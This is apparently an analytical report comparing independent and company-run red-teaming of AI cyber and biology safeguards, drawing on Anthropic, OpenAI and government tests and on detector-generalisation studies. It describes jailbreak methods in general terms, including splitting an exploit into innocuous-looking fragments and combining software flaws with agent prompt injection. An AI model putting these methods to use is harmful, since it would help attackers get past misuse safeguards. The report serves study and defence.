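The clearest comparison is between the unnamed partner and the UK institute. Both were outside Anthropic, chose their own tests and sent single harmful requests to the launch version of Fable 5. The partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public, and none worked. The institute's staff developed their own jailbreak and were getting answers within hours.

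Author overlap can't explain this difference, since neither group had built the safeguards. A more likely explanation is that the partner relied on known attacks while the institute tailored its attacks to these safeguards. Skill may also have mattered, since the institute combined manual and automated methods and had cybersecurity experts probing the model alongside its jailbreakers.

The institute warned readers not to treat the time and effort it needed as a measure of the safeguards' relative robustness. Its results were provisional, the testing period was short, and its staff had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks. A team that already had suitable methods might have been faster. The institute was still working on the attack when Fable 5 came out, and thought changes might let it complete whole tasks.

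The groups also counted different results as success. Bounty participants had to get the model to complete a task. The institute first got the model to answer single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, its jailbreak sometimes got an agent to take several malicious steps, but did not reliably get it to complete a long task. That result might have earned nothing under the bounty's rules, so bounty participants could have found similar partial bypasses that were not included in the totals.

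After about five days using a published technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Trajectory Labs also had some success with single questions and made limited progress with agents. Anthropic mentions this result but does not count it as a universal jailbreak. Answers to single questions could still help a skilled hacker who is stuck on one step.

The testers' freedom to choose tasks does not seem to have decided the outcome by itself. Of the two groups that had it, one found nothing and the other found the most worrying jailbreak of the launch version. Anthropic's own test was also harder for the safeguards to pass than the private bounty. Its attacker completed 5 per cent of the tasks, while bounty participants, who worked from Anthropic's list with less access, completed none. Using the bounty's result as the independent rate would make inflation negative, but the two groups' access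 differed too much for that figure to mean much.

The institute published no success rate that could replace it. Its result shows that the company's preferred measures did not capture at least one jailbreak, but nobody can calculate a numerical difference between that result and those measures.

### From the release to the export controls

More reports of jailbreaks followed the release. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny claimed to have broken the safeguards, but Anthropic denied it. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, reported that 11 jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked.

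0DIN's report and the unnamed partner's finding that no public jailbreak worked could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A bounty programme's catalogue can contain attacks that are not public, and a jailbreak may unblock other forbidden answers but not help with hacking. To compare the two results, testers would need to use the same attacks and the same requests. If the catalogued attacks did unblock serious cyber tasks, the failure would be more embarrassing than one caused by a new jailbreak, because somebody had already recorded those attacks.

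The report that reached the government came from Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Its researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of what followed.

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 that evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The order also affected the company's own foreign-born staff, many of whom needed the models for their work.

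Anthropic complied but objected. It called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Axios reports that company officials had told the administration that the method was relatively simple, that other models could produce the same results, and that it did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

On 26 June the government relaxed the order to let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, which Fortune (2026) puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

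The model with fewer safeguards came back first, but only for organisations the government had approved. For those organisations, limits on who could use the model seem to have reassured officials more than filters on what it would do. Fable 5 depends mostly on filters because anyone can use it.

Before the return, Anthropic trained another classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that the information produced in the remaining cases may be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The 99 per cent figure is for the technique that Anthropic trained against, so it is not evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve by changing that technique.

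Researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change, and Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had imposed the export controls, so the government's technical staff apparently thought well of the safeguards that had prompted its order. However, the only account of their verdict here is Anthropic's, and it includes no attack success rates.

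### Whether the Amazon finding was a blind spot

Anthropic's case rests mainly on a comparison with other models. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to write the exploit demonstration could do so, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. A hacker could therefore have obtained these results without Fable 5.

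On this view, the technique reached only the safety margin, which is still some distance from anything dangerous. Anthropic describes the work in Amazon's report as routine defence. Finding a vulnerability is the first step towards fixing it, and an AI model that refuses to look for flaws is less useful to people who maintain software.

The administration had a different concern, according to Fortune: that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and get round the safeguards against malicious use. Someone with that concern would care less about what Amazon's researchers obtained than about whether the same method could get more out of the models.

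Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could match the outputs in the report, but it does not fully answer whether the technique gave access to Fable 5's unusual abilities. To find out, testers would have to use the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it describes tests of only the reported vulnerabilities.

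The exploit demonstration also complicates the company's argument. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. One demonstration that a small model can reproduce poses little danger, but it is closer to what the classifiers are meant to stop than a list of bugs would be.

Whether this counts as a blind spot depends partly on what Anthropic was looking for. Its main test used offensive tasks, which a technique that only obtained defensive help would not complete. The automated attacker could have found such a technique many times and still scored zero. The test was a reasonable way to measure serious misuse, but it could not measure how easily people got into the safety margin.

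Before the release, one outside tester, the firm ALICE, reported that the classifiers blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently, although it could not get the model to complete any of Anthropic's tasks. Anthropic published these findings in its system card. It apparently knew about the inconsistency but did not consider it serious.

The Amazon finding therefore seems to have exposed a gap in the tests more than a dangerous flaw in the safeguards. Anthropic's tests could not establish how serious the bypass was, and the company had no agreed standard to show officials who disagreed with its view. The evidence that the bypass was minor is fairly good, but most of it comes from Anthropic and concerns the examples in one report.

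### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic responded to the disagreement by proposing a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels, from CJS-0 for a finding that is merely informational to CJS-4 for a critical one. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one before. The rating depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
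- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little skill and effort someone needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, scores zero.

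The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. This rule usefully restricts a company that would prefer a milder rating, but it does not cover the individual scores, which also require judgement.

Capability gain matters most, because a finding that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating, without further scoring. If Anthropic is right that the Amazon technique offered nothing beyond what weaker models could do, it would be rated CJS-0 however easy it was to find or use.

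Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to judge how much harm one jailbreak adds, but it is less reassuring about the total danger. If several companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each could truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds little to what the others already offer. Each jailbreak would then score low on the scale, even though attackers had access to a lot of help.

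It also makes the comparison models very important. The Amazon case was fairly easy because all the models Anthropic tested could write the demonstration. In a harder case, a rival model might find the same vulnerability once in fifty tries, or only after a security expert had pointed it to the right file. The assessor would have to decide whether that counts as the same capability.

The scale also has author overlap, in its success criterion. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Anthropic is also taking feedback from the government and has invited outside criticism. The companies drafting the scale know a lot about jailbreaks, but several of them develop or sell AI models and would benefit if it rated most findings as minor.

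Amazon's involvement offers some protection, since its researchers produced the finding that started the dispute. Independent scoring would offer more. If the developer, the person who found the jailbreak and a government institute each scored it separately, readers could see whether the scale helps the parties agree.

Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes immediately for jailbreaks in the scale's most severe class, and that a new team will monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also promised US government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so that they can attack both before a broad release.

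### Fable 5.1 and a change in the rules

By September, Anthropic had moved the boundary that Amazon's researchers had crossed. It allowed Claude Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but otherwise gave it the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5. It then allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code too. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have than the source code.

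The new rule benefits defenders, and Anthropic had argued for something like it in July. It also makes the safeguards' results harder to compare over time. In a September test, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic's current policy permits both, so neither counted as a failure, although similar behaviour in June had contributed to the model's withdrawal.

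Shade did not produce a working exploit in any of these 24 scenarios. It also tried 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information from two of the dual-use questions. Gray Swan wrote the tasks itself, so this test had less author overlap than most of the June tests. Shade had also learned from attacks that people made in Gray Swan's competitions.

Anthropic also reran its own automated attacker after changing the test. It removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, upgraded the model that checks for false successes, and ran each target model eight times. The attacker had to reach goals that a program could verify, such as encrypting a directory and sending a signal to a server the attacker controlled. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic also retested the older models, which was necessary because changing the tasks can change the score even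 if the safeguards stay the same.

Two of the outside firms from June also returned. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some of them automated, and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests on tasks that required an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that none counted. One consisted of finding and fixing a vulnerability, which the policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had divided the work into requests that looked educational or defensive, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a test for a fix. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or stated the overall aim. When they did state the aim, the safeguards blocked the request.

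Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a less capable model. In three, that model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, which concerned Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote several components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the other model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

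These four sessions show why the success criterion matters. Anthropic does not count them as jailbreaks because Fable 5.1 did not produce a complete exploit alone and the weaker model supplied the critical steps. The earlier bounty's rules also required the tested model to do the key intellectual work. But a hacker has no reason to follow that rule, and a working exploit harms the victim whichever model did the key work.

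Anthropic replies that weaker models could probably have produced comparable exploits without help from Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 added little and the company's count is fair. Anthropic could easily check this by giving the weaker model the same four tasks and human help, but no material from Fable 5.1. It reports no such test. The exploits also targeted documented vulnerabilities, and all the methods were specific to their tasks and took a lot of manual work, so they are weak evidence that the approach would succeed against an unknown flaw.

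The attacks fit the weakness that the June tests suggested. The classifiers react when their input contains enough of a harmful operation, and the testers gave them only fragments. A filter that reads one conversation at a time can't easily detect an operation split across several. Anthropic also monitors usage afterwards, which might reveal the pattern, but the September results don't show whether it would have.

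Anthropic's main conclusion had also changed by then. In June it emphasised that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but in September it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to find and stayed secret might not count as critical, so the new statement rules out less than the old one. Trajectory Labs did separately report that it found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1.

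The September section on cyber robustness includes no bounty results and no test by the UK or US government institute. The UK institute had made the most progress against the launch version of Fable 5 and had been trying to extend its jailbreak to complete agentic tasks. The section therefore doesn't show whether that attack, or an adapted version, would still work on Fable 5.1.

### Fable 5.2 and the pause on new releases

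The next version came out on 9 November, again with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announces that the company has expanded the programmes through which vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Moving legitimate security work to Mythos makes it easier for Anthropic to keep Fable's filters strict for everyone else. The company's checks on applicants then become part of the safeguard, and attacking the classifiers does not test those checks.

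Three weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause does not necessarily mean that Fable 5's filters had failed, because the same filter has to prevent more harm when the model behind it is better at hacking. A bypass that exposes only routine skills in one model could expose dangerous ones in its successor. But the pause suggests that Anthropic did not consider the existing test results sufficient evidence for the next release.

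## OpenAI: hired experts, government institutes and a biology bounty

Anthropic published no government test of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. British government testers have worked much more closely with OpenAI, reading its filters' internal reasoning and meeting its staff about once a week. In 2025 they found seven universal jailbreaks, and American government testers found a way to take over a ChatGPT agent session. But OpenAI supplied the forbidden questions the British testers used, and its policies defined what counted as misuse.

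### How OpenAI recruits and directs outsiders

OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since 2022. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company first decides which risks matter most for a model, then looks for people who know about them. It prioritized natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias in images for DALL-E 3. Recruits may be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms.

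OpenAI then picks the version of the model, writes the instructions and provides an interface. Testers looking for new risks get open-ended instructions, while a more structured campaign may fix the topics and the kind of attacker to imagine. The interface can be a programming interface, which allows automated attacks, or the ordinary product, which is closer to what users will see. It can also be a special feedback site, which can show several answers side by side but tends to steer testers towards narrower tasks.

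Testers usually record their findings in a set format, with a risk rating and their reasons for it. Staff then decide whether each example breaks a policy or whether OpenAI needs a new one. They turn some examples into automated tests that they can rerun on later models. Outside testers' findings sometimes change what OpenAI tests for. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, a common way of encoding text, and OpenAI went on to test whether one model could hide a message for another to decode.

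The outsiders therefore supply attacks and occasionally a new topic, but OpenAI controls the model version, the first list of topics, the policy and the conversion of attacks into automated tests. A test built from an outsider's attack still uses OpenAI's scoring rules, and it becomes a static attack set once the outsider has left. Ahmad and colleagues themselves write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds".

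### The tests of ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and read a user's connected files. As a precaution, the company treated it as capable of helping a novice create a biological threat. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two filters. The first picks out conversations about biology, and the second, a reasoning model, checks whether an answer is too dangerous to show. The company also bans users who seek help creating biological threats.

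The table draws on two OpenAI documents, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025). A dash means that neither document gives the detail.

| Testers | Access | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 experts with biosafety-relevant PhDs | Product before release | Dangerous biology answers | 16 of 179 submissions over OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI, a safety research group | – | Biology jailbreaks | Three partial weaknesses in 40 hours |
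| UK AI Security Institute | Prototypes, filters' reasoning, internal policies | Universal biology jailbreaks | Seven |
| CAISI | Early access, then the released product | Security of the whole agent | Two software flaws, combined into a working attack |

The experts submitted 179 conversations, of which 16 met OpenAI's threshold for serious cases. That 9 per cent is not a success rate, because testers sent in only the conversations they thought worth reporting and OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks failed. The testers considered 110 of the submissions unsafe, so at least 94 of those fell below the threshold. OpenAI had written the scoring guides to match its own idea of how an attacker would proceed. It fixed some of the 16 serious cases before release and decided that the rest were allowed content, but doesn't say how many were in each group.

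All 16 experts had taken part in earlier OpenAI biosafety tests. That probably made them more efficient, but it also gave them time to pick up the company's view of what counts as a dangerous answer.

OpenAI also measured the layers separately. On difficult prompts from the experts, the model alone gave a safe answer 87.9 per cent of the time. The first filter caught 96.0 per cent of biology content, and the second caught 83.8 per cent of dangerous material in a deliberately hard set. If the layers failed independently, about 2.4 per cent of attacks would get through (0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838)).

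A skilled attacker is more likely to succeed than that calculation implies, because they look for one method that defeats every layer. The UK institute found configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters. FAR.AI warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant to biology jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

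### What the UK institute could see

The UK institute began testing in May 2025 with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of filters. OpenAI gave the institute non-public prototypes, models with some safeguards removed, and the text of its biology policies. The testers could read the filter model's reasoning, which helped them see why an attack had failed. OpenAI also switched off account bans and, at times, individual protections.

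Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, the institute found seven universal attacks that later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had patched all seven when it published the system card on launch day, but it was still promising to share the updated system with the institute for further testing. The card therefore shows that OpenAI responded to the attacks, but gives little indication of how long the same testers would have needed to find an eighth.

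The work continued until GPT-5 came out in August and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Among other fixes, OpenAI used a set of the institute's jailbreaks to improve its filters, then tested the filters on the same set.

Real attackers would not have had this access, and OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without it. But once someone has found and shared a jailbreak, anyone may be able to use it without the access.

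The institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, it needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and its attempts set off so many alerts that an ordinary user would probably have been banned. In a separate two-day trial, OpenAI sent its red teamers' traffic through the normal enforcement process, and staff banned every active tester. An attacker could still spread attempts over many accounts, which OpenAI lists among the risks it has to counter.

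OpenAI also tested whether people without biology training could get useful help. It hired contractors with backgrounds in other sciences and technical fields to take two written quizzes, each on a different biological agent, one with ChatGPT agent and one without. Average scores on one quiz were 50.5 per cent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 per cent without, and on the other they were 36.9 and 37.8 per cent. The results make a large benefit unlikely in that setting, but the study was too small to detect a modest one. The contractors had to get past the safeguards themselves, so the quizzes don't show what a novice could do with an expert's jailbreak.

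### Why CAISI found a different kind of flaw

CAISI's team combined specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents. Early access helped the team understand how the product was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two software flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to.

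At first the team thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, CAISI's name for prompt injection against an agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, but they seem to have been in a product that people were already using.

OpenAI relied partly on people who understood models but not computer security, but it also hired several cybersecurity organisations to test the agent before release. OpenAI describes their work as prompt-injection testing, alongside an internal effort that concentrated on injections that could steal data. The biology experts were trying to score well on a biology scoring guide. Neither the prompt-injection testers nor the biology experts had an obvious reason to look for a software flaw that became dangerous only after an injection.

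OpenAI already knew that prompt injections sometimes worked. In its own test of the model without the surrounding defences, the agent resisted only 67 per cent of attacks that told it to fetch sensitive data and send it away. A tester focused only on the model would have counted each successful attack as one failure to follow instructions, whereas a conventional security tester usually treats a failure as a foothold and asks what else the attacker can now reach. But a conventional tester who didn't know about prompt injection might have dismissed the two software flaws as harmless, as CAISI's team did at first.

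This explanation fits the published facts, but OpenAI hasn't released the other testers' instructions or said how long they worked. CAISI may also have had more time or more skilled testers. It used ChatGPT agent itself to help search for the flaws.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), issued for GPT-5.2 in December, described the company's safety measures as largely unchanged. The following April, OpenAI reported targeted red teaming of GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity and biology, along with feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The partners were reporting on real uses of the model, so their number does not measure how hard anyone attacked it.

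The UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of the system card. The jailbreaks worked in long agentic tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected that further testing would reveal similar ones. The institute's 2025 verdict was favourable, but it concerned biology safeguards rather than hacking safeguards, so the two results don't show that the same defences had become weaker.

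OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was far better at hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, without external filters, the model refused 91.5 per cent of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the previous model. Attacking models had written those prompts to beat earlier GPT models, which gave Astra an advantage in the comparison. OpenAI explains this in the card, but it had announced the same two figures without the explanation two days earlier in *Path to Astra* (2026).

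OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training. The published table combines both halves, so readers can't see whether Astra did worse on prompts from that attacker.

Prompt injection results allow a rough comparison of OpenAI's own attacks with those from outsiders. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks hidden in third-party material when tested with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. On Gray Swan's set of 1,810 competition attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had an 8.5 per cent chance of success.

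The number of attempts explains part of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9979^15). The remaining gap of about five percentage points could come from who wrote the attacks, but the scenarios were different too, and real attempts are not independent.

OpenAI's own attackers did better than the outsiders at finding jailbreaks. Four private firms attacked Astra through an interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search, which could also read the model's reasoning and the internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. One measured part of that search used about 200,000 hours of processor time.

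The internal attackers may have succeeded because they had more information, more computing power or better methods. They may also have been held to a lower standard. To count, the firms' jailbreaks had to get prohibited help and then go through a test of how much hacking skill the model retained. OpenAI says only that its own jailbreaks "elicited exploit-development assistance", and the firms could have had similar partial successes that OpenAI didn't count. OpenAI has worked with these firms over several launches so that they know its policies and evaluation criteria. This saves time but may also teach them to look where OpenAI is already looking.

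SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its own list of requests. With safeguards on, the model refused 82.9 per cent of those SecureBio thought it should refuse. In OpenAI's own biology tests, even without the filters, the model's answers were rated safe 99.8 per cent of the time on severe requests and 97.0 per cent on dual-use ones. The figures aren't directly comparable, because SecureBio may forbid requests that OpenAI allows, and an answer SecureBio counts as a failure need not be very dangerous. But the disagreement is about the list of requests, and another team attacking OpenAI's list would not have revealed it.

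The card's jailbreak section includes no result from either government institute. The UK institute contributed tests of alignment and of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured the models' hacking skill with the cyber safeguards disabled, so it doesn't show how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

SecureBio returned to test GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, in several configurations, including one with the biology filters off. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of that configuration rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. With full production safeguards, the model refused them all. Testers who saw only the complete product would have recorded a perfect score and missed that one layer was barely working.

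SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after getting access. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request in the test, but OpenAI already knew which behaviour SecureBio had tested.

### The biology bounty

OpenAI opened a bounty on ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards on the day it released the product. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, defined as a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the bounty's questions from a fresh conversation. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI might, at its discretion, pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

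As with most of Anthropic's bounties, entrants needed an invitation or a successful application. They had to give their affiliation, track record and a short plan, and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Testing began on 29 July, 12 days after the product's public release.

The rules rewarded finding a universal jailbreak quickly more than finding several different ones. Someone who found a second, unrelated universal jailbreak was not guaranteed a prize, although OpenAI would need to fix that one too.

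OpenAI published the bounty's rules but gave no results in the announcement. Its September account of that summer's testing doesn't mention the bounty, and the jailbreak section of the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't include any bounty results. None of these documents reports how many entrants there were, how many hours they spent or whether anyone won. The bounty may have helped OpenAI fix weaknesses, but it gives the public no evidence about how strong the safeguards were.

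Journalists who had not signed such an agreement could publish what they found. NBC News used a simple jailbreak to get weapons-related answers from several OpenAI models, and sent its findings to the company after a call for vulnerability reports in August. OpenAI seemed not to have fixed the problem in several of those models when the story appeared. The July bounty covered only ChatGPT agent, so even a perfect result would not have shown how well the company's other models resisted attacks.

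### Independence or privileged access

Privileged access made testing faster. The UK institute could read why a filter had blocked an attack instead of guessing, and OpenAI's internal attackers had a similar advantage over the four firms that tested Astra. But the institute had also needed only hours to find a jailbreak for single requests in Claude Fable 5, so skill and practice probably explain some of its success.

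Access can't fully explain the UK institute's success, because OpenAI's own staff had at least as much access as any outsider. They could read the same reasoning and policies in early 2025, yet the institute still found seven universal attacks that the safeguards did not stop. OpenAI has not said how hard its staff had already searched. If they had searched hard, the result is some evidence that fresh attackers find what insiders miss, but if they had barely started, a determined internal team might have found the same attacks.

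CAISI and SecureBio benefited more from asking their own questions. CAISI examined the whole computer system instead of a list of forbidden answers, and SecureBio used a test it had designed. Both also needed help from OpenAI, which gave CAISI early access to the agent and SecureBio a version without filters.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving an internal team and an outside team the same access, questions and time on the same unpatched version, and giving a second outside team only the ordinary product. It came close to comparing two such outside teams in the summer of 2025, but the bounty hunters started after OpenAI had patched the institute's seven attacks, and OpenAI's published accounts don't include the bounty hunters' results.

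## Attack detectors tested on attacks from unfamiliar authors

OpenAI's outside testers differed from its own staff in access, time and skill, and the earlier cases have the same problem. Researchers who study attack detectors can avoid much of it by keeping the detector's design and the test procedure the same and changing only whose examples the detector is trained on. If the detector then does worse on attacks from unfamiliar authors, unequal access can't be the reason, though those attacks may still be harder to detect.

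### Questions written by a few people

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It examined three datasets used to train and test language models, and did not involve safeguards. Paid workers wrote the examples. For OpenBookQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions based on a science fact, and for CommonsenseQA, questions about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

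In each case a small group of people wrote most of the material. One person wrote 24 per cent of OpenBookQA.

Geva and colleagues first labeled each example with a code identifying its writer. The code contains no information about science or everyday life, but it made the model more accurate on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance. The model could apparently use regularities in how each person wrote questions and answers. It could also often identify a question's writer from the text alone, at least for the most productive writers of the two smaller datasets.

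The researchers then removed every example by a group of five less productive writers from the training data and tested the model on those examples. For comparison, they trained another copy and tested it on a random sample of the same size. They did this for five groups in each dataset.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without writer's code | Accuracy with code | Change when the writers were new |
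|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −12 to −23 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −5 to +3 points |

The OpenBookQA groups had only about 45 to 130 questions each, so the individual figures are rough, but accuracy fell for all five.

Geva and colleagues checked whether new writers had simply written harder questions. They left out each of the five most productive writers in each dataset in turn, then moved 10 to 30 per cent of that person's examples back into training while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would be surprising if the questions were just difficult. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI, which is much larger and less dominated by a few people, probably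 because the model had already seen enough styles.

In a second experiment, closer to red teaming, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019, *Adversarial NLI*) paid people to write sentences that a model would misjudge. The writers saw the model's confidence after each try and could try again. The team kept some writers' examples out of training and found "negligible differences" in models' results on them.

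The effect looks small in the published figures. After training on the other writers, three models scored 3 to 5 points lower on the reserved writers' examples than on the whole test set, which included those examples. Before that training, one of the models, RoBERTa, scored 31.1 per cent on the whole test set and 31.4 per cent on the reserved part, so the reserved examples don't seem to have been harder. The drop in OpenBookQA was far larger. The effect of an unfamiliar author seems to depend heavily on how many authors the model has already seen.

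### How a random split hides the drop

Suppose a school wants a detector for attempts to get essays out of its homework tutor. Four pupils each write 100 attacks, and each has a favourite approach. The detector might catch 95 per cent of attacks from a pupil whose other attacks were in its training data, but from a new pupil it might catch only those that contain a general clue, such as the word "essay".

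| Pupil | Favourite approach | Caught in random split | Caught in split by author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Poses as a teacher | 19 of 20 | 60 of 100 |
| Ben | Asks for one paragraph at a time | 19 of 20 | 25 of 100 |
| Cleo | Asks for a speech | 19 of 20 | 40 of 100 |
| Dan | Mixes two languages | 19 of 20 | 35 of 100 |
| All | | 76 of 80 (95%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

For the random split, the school trains the detector on 80 attacks from each pupil and tests it on the other 20. The detector has then learned all four pupils' habits, which is easy to miss because none of the test attacks appeared in training. For the split by author, the school trains the detector four times, each time leaving out a different pupil and testing on that pupil's attacks. The detection rate is 55 percentage points lower, although the attacks and the detector's design are the same.

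The 95 per cent is a good forecast of what will happen if the same four pupils keep attacking, but it gives very little information about how a fifth pupil's attacks would fare.

The school can also copy the check for difficulty by adding ten of Ben's attacks to the detector's training data and testing it on his other 90. If the detection rate jumps from 25 to 90 per cent, his attacks were unfamiliar to the detector rather than difficult, and adding a few examples from each new attacker would help a lot.

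### Leaving out a whole collection

Most studies of real attack detectors have left a whole collection of attacks out of training, rather than one person's attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 public collections containing about 105,000 prompts. They include jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails, attempts to extract a password, and harmless material such as office emails from the energy company Enron. The paper's detector is a probe, like the first stage of Anthropic's newer classifiers, and scores each prompt.

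Fomin measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when the test collection was absent from training. Three other models showed the same pattern, and the drops ranged from about 0.08 to 0.17.

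Part of that drop may come from the calculation. Leaving out one collection at a time produces a separate probe for each, and Fomin pooled all their scores. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe separates attacks from harmless prompts well. The accuracy figures for single collections avoid this problem:

| Collection | Contents | Accuracy, collection in training | Accuracy, collection left out |
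|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction only | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails only | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row shows that unfamiliar material causes false alarms as well as missed attacks. The share of harmless emails that the probe flagged rose from under 1 per cent to 17 per cent.

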